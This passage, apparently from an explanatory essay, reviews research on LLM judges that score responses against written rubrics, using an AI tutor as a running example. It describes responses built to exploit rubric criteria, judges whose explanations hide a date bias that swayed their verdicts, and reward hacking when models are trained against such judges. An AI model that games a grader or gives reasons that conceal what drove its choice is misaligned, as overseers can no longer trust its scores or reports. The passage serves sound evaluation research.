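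Judges that wrote their own rubrics chose the better response about 58% of the time. Human-written rubrics raised accuracy by 27 percentage points. Giving the judges more computation didn't close the gap, because accuracy kept improving with human rubrics but soon levelled off with the judges' own. Three scalar reward models scored between 47% and 50%, no better than guessing. All these figures would probably be higher on ordinary pairs, where the better response less often looks like the worse one.

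The models were good at checking explicit instructions but often missed requirements that the instructions only implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the request doesn't mention them. A tutor's duty to withhold the answer is easy to miss in the same way. *RubricRAG* (2026) found a similar problem in health, where model-written rubrics captured some of the general intent but missed detailed clinical criteria. Showing the model expert rubrics for similar questions helped.

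The experts in RubricBench wrote criteria for tasks such as chat and coding, not for a profession. A company would also need to change their method before using it for a role, because it keeps only the criteria that experts agree on. Teachers, for example, may well disagree about whether a tutor should ever show a full solution, and the method would then drop any criterion on that question. An auditor would want the rubric to state the company's position on it, so that people could object.

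### Do the verdicts follow from the text?

Reading a rubric isn't enough to show how a judge will apply it. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, therefore treat the judge and the rubric together as one measuring instrument:

$$M_{J,r}(p, x) = J(p, x; r)$$

- $J$ is the judge and $r$ the rubric.
- $p$ is the prompt and $x$ the response.
- $M_{J,r}(p, x)$ is the score that this combination of judge and rubric gives the response.

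Changing the rubric changes the measurement, even if the judge stays the same. A rubric can also sound sensible but measure badly. Roy and colleagues give the example of a shop that accepts returns of electronics within 30 days. A judge told to look for "helpful, factual, and clear" replies might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises 60 days.

Their audit, published in May 2026, covers four properties:

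- *Structural adequacy* is whether each criterion is well formed. Three models vote on whether it covers a single behaviour, avoids contradictions, can be checked from the response, gives concrete conditions for high and low scores, and has a clear scope.
- *Reliability* is whether scores stay the same across different judges, repeated runs and paraphrases of the criterion.
- *Preference fit* is whether the rubric captures what people prefer, including how well a judge using it predicts their choices.
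- *Adversarial robustness* is how hard it is to score well while violating the purpose of a criterion.

To test robustness, one model writes responses designed to exploit a criterion, and the judge scores them from 0 to 10. Another model, which doesn't see the scores, decides which responses are real exploits. The *fool rate* is the share of attempts that score at least 7 and that this model confirms as exploits.

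Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six methods on four datasets of human preferences. The table shows four of the methods, with three versions of PReMISE's rubrics. AgentEval writes criteria from a description of the task, while the others derive them from preference data. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

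| Source of the rubric | Agreement between judges | Fool rate | Correct predictions of people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| PReMISE, original | 0.53 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, rewritten to resist exploits | 0.52 | 36.0% | 64.9% |
| PReMISE, selected for preference fit | 0.50 | 43.2% | 68.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 29.7% | 68.7% |

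No method was best on every measure. For an auditor, the most important lesson is that "agreement is not validity", as Roy and colleagues put it, because judges can agree closely on scores that a bad response can easily exploit. On one dataset, agreement between judges was almost the same with the Inverse CAI rubric (0.805) as with the AgentEval rubric (0.811), but the fool rates were 68.7% and 29.5% respectively.

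A low fool rate can also be misleading, because criteria that rarely apply are hard to exploit, while precise ones give an attacker a clear target. On the dataset where Roy and colleagues checked how many criteria apply, only 3% of Auto-Rubric's criteria applied to a typical prompt.

A model rewrites a criterion to make it harder to exploit, using a fixed set of repairs such as score caps and clauses about what not to reward. One criterion rewarded "strong reasoning ability and logical thinking". The rewritten version requires the response to identify its assumptions, show the intermediate steps and reach a conclusion that follows from them. It also caps the score at 2 out of 5 if any step contradicts a stated premise. A tutoring company could likewise specify that "asks a guiding question" earns no credit if the question comes after the answer.

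These rewrites lowered the fool rate by about ten points with little loss of agreement. The rates are approximate because a model labels which responses contain exploits. In a check of 42 responses, three people agreed by majority with 16 of the 22 exploits the model reported and found three it had missed.

Selecting a rubric raised accuracy in predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, but the judges did about as well with no rubric. They averaged 68.2% when giving a direct verdict, compared with 68.3% using the selected rubric. The selection step mostly recovered accuracy that the judges had lost by using the original rubric.

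Matching people's preferences may also be the wrong goal for a role. The selection step drops a criterion if the responses people preferred don't score higher on it often enough. If annotators preferred full solutions, this step would drop a tutor's criterion such as "leaves the final step to the student". Roy and colleagues say their method isn't meant for rubrics that should override preferences, such as hard policy constraints. An auditor could still use the other parts of the audit for a tutor, but compare the judge's verdicts with teachers' verdicts instead of general preferences.

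### Can one judge audit another?

Teachers' time is expensive, so an auditor might use a second model to check the judge's verdicts. This works only if the second model tends to be right where the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge gets 20 of 100 pass/fail verdicts wrong and the second model repeats 16 of those errors. Comparing their verdicts would reveal only four of the errors, and the other 16 would appear confirmed.

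The study by Rao and Callison-Burch suggests that comparing AI judges only with each other can seriously mislead an auditor. It found that language models repeat most of the confident errors of two classifiers. On all seven sets of responses with graded criteria, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. In a set of essays by language learners, people placed 36% of the ratings in the top two levels, but none of the three main language models placed more than about 4% there. An auditor who compared these models only with each other could easily conclude that the essays were weak.

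Better models and larger panels didn't solve the problem. When Rao and Callison-Burch replaced the three language models with more expensive ones from the same companies, the new models repeated 95% of the most confident errors made by one classifier, Jev. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 52%. The researchers also tried juries that took the median verdict, but none was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

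Some of these errors may not be the judges' fault. Where several people had rated each response, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters disagreed on. The raters also had each benchmark's original instructions, while the judges read versions that Rao and Callison-Burch had written. If those versions left out a convention that the raters followed, the judges may have correctly applied a flawed text. Agreement among judges would hide that flaw too.

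Other studies support the same caution about juries. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on research and coding tasks and found that majority voting consistently helped, with diminishing returns. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, found that majority votes were wrong on 19% to 37% of items across five benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, where the task was to predict which answer people preferred, a panel of 17 judges was wrong 34% of the time.

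Ba and colleagues propose a score for finding risky verdicts without human labels. It rises when the panel is nearly split, when a judge's confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' answers predict, or when verdicts depend on details such as the order of the answers. Among the half of items with the lowest scores, the error rate was 19.5% on Chatbot Arena and 6.2% on MMLU, a set of questions with known answers. The score can help an auditor decide which verdicts people should check first, but people should also check some verdicts with low scores.

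### Do the reasons show what produced the verdict?

A judge's explanation can describe a reply accurately without revealing what determined the verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *The Judge Who Never Admits* by giving pairs of answers made-up dates, 1950 for one and 2025 for the other. They then swapped the dates, left the answers unchanged, and checked whether the judge's choice moved with the dates and whether its explanation mentioned them. The shift below is how many percentage points more often a judge chose an answer when it carried the newer date.

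| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Mentioned the date | Shift, creative writing | Mentioned the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |

The largest shift on creative writing was 71 points, for Claude 3 Haiku, which never mentioned the date. A judge could reasonably prefer a recent answer to a factual question, but it should then say so. Preferring one story to another because of its date is much harder to justify. An auditor reading only the explanations would have missed nearly all of this bias.

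These are older models, and the prompt asked only for the better response and a short reason. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that a list of criteria can move a judge's reasoning further from the text. They tested five small open models on pairs of summaries. In one experiment, they padded a summary with redundant text and measured how many more verdicts went in its favour.

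| Method | Verdicts that moved to the padded summary | Explanations that echoed the padding |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a brief reason | 4–11% | 30–55% |
| Reasoning through four criteria first | 9–14% | 48–70% |
| Evidence fixed before scoring | 0–2% | 15–26% |

The four criteria were accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Redundant text should count against conciseness, but a judge can also present it as evidence of completeness. So the criteria may have made a preference for length look justified.

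In the most resistant method, the judge first writes notes on each criterion and cites the passages that support them, without choosing a winner. It then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can't change. An auditor can check the cited passages, and the judge has less opportunity to invent evidence for a choice it has already made. However, Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and studied only summaries. A judge could also choose its evidence selectively when writing the notes.

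Longer reasoning isn't necessarily a better record of how a judge reached its verdict. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a study in which researchers removed steps from models' medical reasoning. Only about 10% of the steps individually affected the answer, and removing steps improved predictions about as often as it harmed them. The other 90% weren't necessarily useless, since some may have mattered only in combination, but an auditor can't assume that each step contributed to the verdict.

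Asking another model whether the reasons are correct is a poor check. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated the correctness of explanations of why a request had been denied. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and these ratings barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. The AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

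A more specific question worked much better. When the researchers asked whether changing exactly the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, one judge scored 0.97 at identifying the explanations for which this was true. But the researchers needed an exact check of the outcomes to show that this judge was reliable enough to use.

An auditor can ask a similar question about the tutor and test the answer directly. If the judge's stated reason for passing the worked solution was that it "invites the student to check the answer", the auditor can delete the invitation and run the judge again. If the verdict changes, the invitation mattered, though other things may have too. Otherwise, the invitation wasn't necessary for the verdict.

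Even a reason that fails this test can be useful, because the auditor can compare it with the rubric. A verdict that treats an invitation to check a finished answer as leaving the final step to the student is wrong, whatever produced it. The auditor also has to check the verdict itself, because Han and Kim's judges sometimes described a conversation correctly and then reached the opposite verdict from the one the rule required.

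### Is a misapplied standard worse than an unreadable one?

Written standards can give false assurance. A school might read the tutor's rubric, approve it, and assume that the tutor learned to follow it. But if the rubric forbids worked solutions and the judge passes them anyway, the school has approved a standard that training didn't enforce. The school couldn't make this mistake with a scalar reward model, because there is no text to approve.

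A written standard makes failures easier to locate and repair. If an AI tutor gives away answers, an auditor can check whether the rubric lacks a criterion against doing so, gives it too little weight, or words it in a way the judge misreads. The company can then add the criterion, raise its weight, or reword it, then test again. With a scalar reward model, the auditor could establish that the model gives higher scores to worked solutions, but would find it much harder to say why or which part of the training data to change.

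The reply is stronger only if the company pays to have the verdicts audited. Some failures also leave no trace in the documents. The explanations may omit an irrelevant cue that changed the verdict, or a premise the judge added to settle a conflict between duties. If several judges misread a criterion in the same way, their agreement will make the scores look more trustworthy. A school that sees only the rubric and a high rate of agreement between judges therefore has little evidence about what the tutor learned.

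Human checks can cover a sample of the judge's verdicts. Suppose teachers independently assess a random sample of 200 replies on "leaves the final step to the student" and disagree with the judge on 40 of them. The disagreement rate is 20%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. The auditor can report that figure alongside the rubric and look through the 40 replies for the wording or type of problem that misled the judge.

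## Can a role norm be changed by editing the text?

Suppose an audit shows that the tutor's judge passes replies it should fail, and the company rewrites the criterion. The edit works if it changes the verdicts the company wanted to change and leaves the others alone. Checking this requires two kinds of edit. A *threshold edit* makes the rubric stricter or more lenient, so verdicts should move in a known direction. An *equivalent rewrite* keeps the same standard in different words, so no verdicts should change.

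Either test is misleading without the other. A judge that never reads the rubric passes every equivalent rewrite, and a judge that changes its verdict whenever the text changes looks very responsive to threshold edits. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about edits to the answer, and proves that a score weighting the two tests equally can't distinguish these two broken judges. In the paper's experiments on scientific claims, seven judges would have looked excellent if only stability had been measured. They kept their verdicts after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of edits that made a claim go beyond its evidence.

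### Rewrites that should change nothing

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran both tests on the rubric. Their judges read a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then return "safe" or "unsafe". The policy lists six kinds of unsafe behavior, such as helping with fraud or sharing a user's data without authorization. The researchers kept 500 records fixed and edited the policy. The table shows their edits to one clause, "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

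| Edit | Result | Should verdicts change? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | The clause becomes passive, with "unless" instead of "without" | No |
| Synonyms | "Prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent" | No |
| Exception first | Sharing is acceptable with verified authorization, and otherwise a violation | No |
| Irrelevant notes | The clause gains a version number and a review date | No |
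| Weaker duty | "Should avoid" replaces "must not" | Possibly |
| Safe behavior first | The clause describes proper handling before the violation | Possibly |

A language model wrote the rewrites, and three people checked the meaning of those in the first three rows. They compared each pair on six points:

- how strong the duty is
- which behavior it covers
- which exceptions apply
- who has to justify the action
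- which verdict applies in case of doubt
- how serious a risk has to be

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three people found all six points unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

A professional might still disagree with some of these changes. The synonym example replaces "authorization" with "consent", but a court can authorize the release of a client's records without the client's consent. An AI judge for the financial adviser role would therefore have a good reason to treat the two clauses differently.

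Weng and colleagues allowed for chance variation much as Kim and colleagues did when they reversed scoring scales. They ran the original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which those verdicts differed:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

- $P_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of verdicts that change after a rewrite.
- $P_{\text{jitter}}$ is the share that change when the judge repeats the same prompt.
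- $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ is the *excess flip rate*, the part that the rewrite accounts for.

With this correction, GPT-5.4-mini looks more stable than Claude Haiku 4.5 when the exception moves, because its excess was 2.7 points, compared with 6.4. Without it, GPT-5.4-mini would look less stable, because about 9.5% of its verdicts changed, compared with 7.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

The next table gives the excess flip rates for all the judges. The last column shows, without subtracting the repeat rate, how many verdicts changed when the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one.

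| Judge | Changed on repeating | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exception first | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

In the paper's headline result, equivalent rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts above the repeat rate. Gemini 3 Flash reached 10.4% when only the sentence structure changed, but its figures are less certain because it often returned output that the researchers couldn't read as a verdict. GPT-5.4-mini's excess across all three rewrites was small enough to be chance. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the study, showed no excess.

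Moving the exception had the largest effect on three of the four smaller judges. SafePyramid also found that judges make many mistakes with exceptions, but here only the exception's position changed. In one case, an agent republished a copyrighted article from a public health website. Human labelers considered this safe, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also labeled it safe in all three runs with the original policy. When the exception came first, it returned "unsafe" and cited the ban on sharing private information without authorization, even though the article was already public. Putting authorization first seems to have led the judge to check for it where it didn't apply.

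The irrelevant notes changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts before any correction for repeats, and 35 of the 43 changes were towards "unsafe". A company should therefore keep its rubrics' version numbers and review dates outside the text the judge reads.

### Edits that should change verdicts

For the threshold edit, Weng and colleagues wrote strict and lenient versions of the same six-part policy. Under the strict version, any sharing of user data is unsafe unless the user explicitly authorized that exact recipient, and the judge should choose "unsafe" when in doubt. Under the lenient version, an "unsafe" verdict requires clear evidence that the user did not authorize the recipient, or significant harm, and the judge should lean towards "safe" in borderline cases.

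Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts from each of the four smaller judges. Of those 398 changes, 397 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as expected, and so did all 118 of GPT-5.6-sol's changes. These judges use the policy they receive, so editing a standard can change their verdicts.

It is much less certain that the judges changed the right number of verdicts. Many of the records have two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record *clear* if the two labels agree. The four smaller judges changed 30% to 68% of their verdicts on clear records, even though the human labels there didn't depend on strictness. Some of these changes may be correct, because the researchers' policies weren't the standards the labelers used. Still, a company that wants its tutor to be slightly stricter could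 easily end up with one that is stricter than it wanted.

A subtle edit may have too little effect. Replacing "must not" with "should avoid" produced excess flip rates between −2.5 and 6.1 points, about the same as the equivalent rewrites. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. That is a fair description of changing a single "must" to "should", but it overstates the case for the strict-to-lenient switch, which changed many more verdicts than any rewrite. A company that wants a different threshold would do better to describe the cases on either side of it than to change one verb.

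### The Policy Invariance Score and the Judge Card

Weng and colleagues combine three results into a *Policy Invariance Score* from 0 to 1:

$$\text{PIS} = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - 5\big(0.4\,[\Delta_{\text{flip}}]_+ + 0.3\,(1 - R_{\text{dir}}) + 0.3\,U\big)\Big)$$

- $[\Delta_{\text{flip}}]_+$ is the excess flip rate over all equivalent rewrites, counted as 0 if it is negative.
- $R_{\text{dir}}$ is the share of strict-to-lenient changes that go in the intended direction.
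- $U$ is the share of all flips after rewrites that occur on clear records with an equivalent rewrite, where the researchers see no excuse for a change.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had an excess rate of 3.6%, perfect direction and a $U$ of 31%. The inner brackets come to $0.0144 + 0 + 0.093$, or about 0.107. Multiplying that by 5 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of about 0.46 (0.47 with unrounded inputs), which the researchers call "Fragile". GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.70, DeepSeek-V3.2 0.28, and Gemini 3 Flash between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how one counts its unreadable output.

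GPT-5.6-sol scored 0.54, with no excess flips and perfect direction. Its whole penalty comes from $U$, which was also 31%. But $U$ doesn't account for changes that occur when the same prompt is repeated. Three of the five kinds of rewrite behind this figure were equivalent, and about two-thirds of the records with ambiguity labels were clear. If a judge's flips were pure noise and spread evenly across these rewrites and records, $U$ would be about 40%. So GPT-5.6-sol was sometimes inconsistent on clear cases, but the 31% doesn't show that rewording the policy caused this.

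The score has other odd properties. A judge that changed only one verdict in a thousand, on a clear record after an equivalent rewrite, would have a $U$ of 100% and a score of 0. A judge that changed a single verdict after the strict-to-lenient switch would get full marks for direction, because $R_{\text{dir}}$ ignores how many verdicts changed. The separate results are therefore more useful than the total.

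The *Judge Card* reports those results. It records the judge's exact version, the date, the policy, the test cases and the settings. It then gives the repeat rate, the excess flip rate for each kind of rewrite, the number of threshold changes in each direction, the flips on clear cases and any unreadable output.

A card is valid only for the policy the researchers tested. When Weng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest excess flip rate of the four smaller judges to the highest, at 6.1%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.5%. A tutoring company therefore can't use a card about agent safety to choose a judge. Both policies were short, and the researchers say they don't know whether their results hold for rubrics with hundreds of clauses.

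Neither a general benchmark nor agreement between judges reliably shows whether an edit to a rubric is good. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that natural-looking refinements to a rubric can cut a judge's accuracy in a target domain by up to 27.9% while preserving its benchmark performance. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with each other but didn't make them agree more with people.

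### Same text, different judge

Weng and colleagues later repeated part of their study with the same number of runs, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48. They note that the provider may have changed the model in the meantime. If so, the standard the judge applied changed without any edit to the text.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied such changes under controlled conditions. They kept the rubric fixed and replaced each of three open-weight judges with its successor. The judges scored proposals for machine-learning research, some with flaws that human reviewers had identified. Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score as

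$$s_v(x) = g_v\big(w_v^\top z(x) + b_v\big)$$

- $x$ is the proposal and $v$ is the version of the judge.
- $z(x)$ lists the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and evidence.
- $w_v$ is how much each quality counts for that version.
- $b_v$ is its general leniency.
- $g_v$ converts the result to the scoring scale.

A new version can change any of these, and the remedy depends on which:

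| What changes | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency, $b_v$ | All scores rise or fall, but the order stays the same | Adjust the scores |
| Importance of qualities, $w_v$ | Some proposals swap places | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| Conversion to the scale, $g_v$ | Proposals of different quality get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

The formula is a simplification, since nobody can observe $w_v$ directly. It applies best to a judge that gives one overall score. If a judge returns a verdict on each criterion and software adds up the verdicts, a new version can change the verdicts but not the company's weights.

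The table below shows how many of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Some also change when the scoring is repeated with the same version, so the last column counts only the changes beyond that number.

| Replacement | Average change in strictness | Top 30% that changed | Beyond the repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter by 0.11, possibly chance | 39% | 35 points |
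| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient by 0.45 | 59% | 14 points |

With Gemma, the new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Because these changes largely cancelled out, the average would have hidden the problem. Adjusting every score by the same amount couldn't fix it.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so a judge like this would provide almost no training signal. Someone who read its comments would have had little reason to suspect a fault, because it wrote specific comments on each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it also found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones.

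Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in Mistral Small 3.2's scores, but made little difference to the older version's. A rubric that works with one judge may therefore need different wording for its successor. The loss of spread also depended on the task, since the same model could still tell good from bad when it reviewed code. A company needs to record the text and the judge together and test that combination on its own material.

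Other studies suggest that newer versions aren't reliably better or stricter. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Zhang and Yang compared eight judges on four datasets and reported a robust gain in accuracy only from the 1.7-billion to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. For *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Sunkavalli had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian student essays with the official rubric. All five changes of version shifted the average mark. The largest shift, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, lowered it by 133 points out of 1,000, so a school that made this change between terms could have mistaken the drop for a decline in writing.

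Sunkavalli also compared the judges' strictness under a paraphrased rubric. In Portuguese, the order from most lenient to strictest stayed nearly the same, but it changed considerably on a separate set of English essays. A correction for one judge's strictness may therefore stop working after a seemingly harmless edit to the rubric.

### Changing one criterion for the tutor

Suppose the tutoring company has a criterion with a negative weight: "The tutor states the final answer to the student's problem before the student has found it." The company also wants to stop the tutor from giving away intermediate steps. In the specification by Ghate and colleagues, "over-scaffolding a single sub-step" is only a partial violation. Under the company's new criterion, stating the result of a step is a breach: "The tutor states the result of any step in the student's problem before the student has found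 it."

The company also needs an equivalent rewrite of the current text. Since moving exceptions caused the most trouble, it could put the permission first: "Once the student has found the final answer, the tutor may state it. Stating it earlier is a breach." These are the verdicts that the company should expect for the equation $3x + 5 = 20$:

| Tutor's reply | Current text | Equivalent rewrite | New text |
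|---|---|---|---|
| Works through to $x = 5$ | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| States that $3x = 15$ and asks for $x$ | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| Asks how to get rid of the 5 | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Solves a different equation as an example | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Confirms $x = 5$ after the student has found it | No breach | No breach | No breach |

Only the second reply should change, and only with the new text. The company can then test the edit as follows:

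1. **Fix the test cases.** Collect about 240 pairs of student messages and tutor replies from every subject the tutor covers, including exceptions and borderline cases. By the formula that Weng and colleagues use, about 185 cases are enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an excess flip rate of 5 points when the repeat rate is 5%. Detecting 3 points takes about 477. Tools such as *SANE* (2026) can generate cases with a known expected relation between scores, but teachers should check them.
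2. **Label the cases before running the judge.** Teachers decide which replies are breaches under the current text and which under the new text. They also confirm that the equivalent rewrite means the same as the current text. Keep some cases aside, so that nobody chooses a wording because it happens to suit the test.
3. **Measure the repeat rate.** Fix the judge's version and settings, and run the current text three times.
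4. **Run the equivalent rewrite.** If it changes clearly more verdicts than repetition does, look for the phrase responsible and reword the criterion before going further.
5. **Run the new text on the same replies.** Compare each change with the teachers' labels. If the judge reads the whole rubric in one call, check its verdicts on the other criteria too, in case of rubric interference.
6. **Rescore older replies with the new text.** Otherwise, a comparison of the tutor's scores before and after the edit would mix a change in the tutor with a change in the standard.

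Suppose teachers expect 60 of the 240 replies to become breaches, and the judge changes 48 of them. Among the other 180, it wrongly changes four to breaches and two to non-breaches. The edit worked on 80% of its targets and changed 3.3% of the verdicts it should have left alone. If the repeat rate is also about 3%, the unwanted changes may be noise. The 12 missed replies are a bigger concern, and the company should read them to see what the new wording fails to cover.

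*Rubrics Carry the Standard* compares versions of a rubric with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the items whose verdicts changed. Here, 52 verdicts changed to a breach and two changed the other way, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the test would give the same result if those 52 changes had been on the wrong replies, so it can't replace the teachers' labels.

The company should save the rubric, the judge's version and settings, the test cases and the results together. When it replaces the judge, it can then run the unchanged rubric on the same replies. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses the problem of telling a change in the judge from a change in the system it scores. Reusing the same replies helps because later changes in the system can't affect them. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 fixed essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes with high probability,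 but the smallest change, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100.

All these checks concern the judge. The tutor still behaves as the old scores taught it until the company trains it again.

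## What does a model learn when it is trained against such a judge?

Students talk to the tutor and never see the judge. The tutor usually doesn't see the rubric either, even during training, and learns only from the scores. Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO, which compares each reply's score with those of the others written for the same prompt:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{s}$$

- $R_i$ is the rubric score of reply $i$.
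- $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group.
- $A_i$ is the *advantage*. Training makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the tutor writes one hint, which scores 0.8, and one worked solution, which scores 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Over thousands of messages, such differences shift the tutor towards hints. Training has then put the norm that the company wrote down back into weights, this time the tutor's, where the company can examine it only by testing.

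Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this transfer in models trained on medical and scientific questions. They call their measure the *self-internalization gap*:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

- $x$ is the prompt and $C$ is its rubric.
- $y$ is an answer that the trained model writes with the rubric in its instructions.
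- $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the same model assigns to that answer, without or with the rubric.

The gap is normally negative, and the closer it gets to zero, the less the rubric changes the model's answer. The gap closely followed the scores of a panel of stronger judges, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. It kept closing until the end of training when a good judge supplied the training scores, but with a weaker judge it stopped closing partway through, even though the training score kept rising.

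The transfer was far from complete. The untrained model scored 0.75 out of 1 in medicine when its instructions included the criteria. In the runs with the weaker judge, the trained model always scored at least 0.45 below what it could reach when shown the criteria. Part of that gap is unsurprising, since criteria written for one medical question reveal much of the answer. A role's duties are more general, and the models that Ghate and colleagues tested often breached them even when their instructions included the specification.

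### Editing the rubric after training

An edit to the rubric affects the tutor only through more training, so the company needs to know how much that training would change the tutor. Researchers have done few experiments on this. Yu and colleagues trained a model on a new written principle, but the model hadn't learned an earlier version of it.

*RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest test of a small edit. The model trains on pairs of better and worse answers with the rubric in its context, rather than on a reward from a judge, and the researchers gradually withdraw the rubric before training ends. The 234-token rubric had a clause on factual grounding that prohibited unsupported assertions but left unclear what counted as common knowledge. The edit added seven words, so that facts had to come from the given information or "explicitly sourced common knowledge".

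Chen and colleagues then continued training the same 4-billion-parameter model twice, once with the old text and once with the new. Both runs used the same answer pairs in the same order, with the same settings and random seed.

| Benchmark | Before | More training, old text | More training, new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, conversation | 6.93 | 6.419 | 6.825 |
| WildBench, conversation | 3.727 | 3.781 | 3.836 |
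| Arena-Hard, conversation | 53.0% | 54.6% | 54.5% |
| BBH, reasoning | 15.0% | 18.1% | 17.8% |
| MATH-Hard, mathematics | 64.2% | 63.8% | 63.7% |

The edit made little difference except on MT-Bench, where it prevented most of the drop that further training with the old text had caused. The experiment used one seed, so even that difference could be chance. The feedback that prompted the edit also came from items in the final test. None of these benchmarks specifically measures factual grounding, so the experiment shows that seven words can affect a trained model, but not that the model adopted the norm they expressed.

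RubricOpt has a useful rule for deciding when to edit a rubric. If the rubric already states the requirement that the model is failing, the problem is in the learning, and the rubric should stay as it is. The rubric should be edited only if it omits the requirement or states it incompletely. A tutoring company could apply the same rule before changing "leaves the final step to the student". But RubricOpt lets the trained model diagnose its own failures and propose the edits. Chen and colleagues warn that this can reinforce the model's biases, so it would be safer to have teachers propose edits to a tutor's duties.

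### Does the order of the edits matter?

A company that has revised its rubric many times might want to start again with a fresh model and only the latest version. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested this on medical tasks. The method alternates between training the model and adapting the rubric. After each stage, it gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps failing and may reword one unclear criterion. The rewording must preserve the original requirement and improve agreement with a reference panel.

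| Training | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG, dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Ordinary GRPO with a fixed judge | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Final rubric from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Rubric revised during training | 13.02 | 26.35 |

Training with only the final rubric recovered 5.0% and 20.7% of the gains. Fan and Yoon infer that the model learns partly from the sequence of revisions, since a requirement that helps late in training may be the wrong one to stress at the start. That is plausible, but each result comes from one training run. The final rubric also did worse than ordinary GRPO, which suggests either that it suited only a model that had been through the earlier stages or that these results vary a lot between runs.

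Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, got nearly the opposite result. Their system also revises the rubric during training, using a stored history of the model's failures and of earlier edits. When they froze the final rubric and trained a new model with it, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was 40.9%, compared with 41.2% with live revisions and 38.9% with the initial rubric. Across seven benchmarks, training with the frozen final rubric produced 70% to 100% of the improvement that live revisions had produced over the initial rubric.

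The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Fan and Yoon measured gains over an untrained model, while Wu and colleagues measured gains over a model trained with the initial rubric. The tasks and the kinds of edit also differed. So a company shouldn't assume that training with the latest rubric will reproduce its current tutor, and should keep the earlier versions and the training record too. None of these experiments tested an edit that reverses a norm, such as forbidding worked solutions that the previous rubric rewarded.

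### When the judge gives credit by mistake

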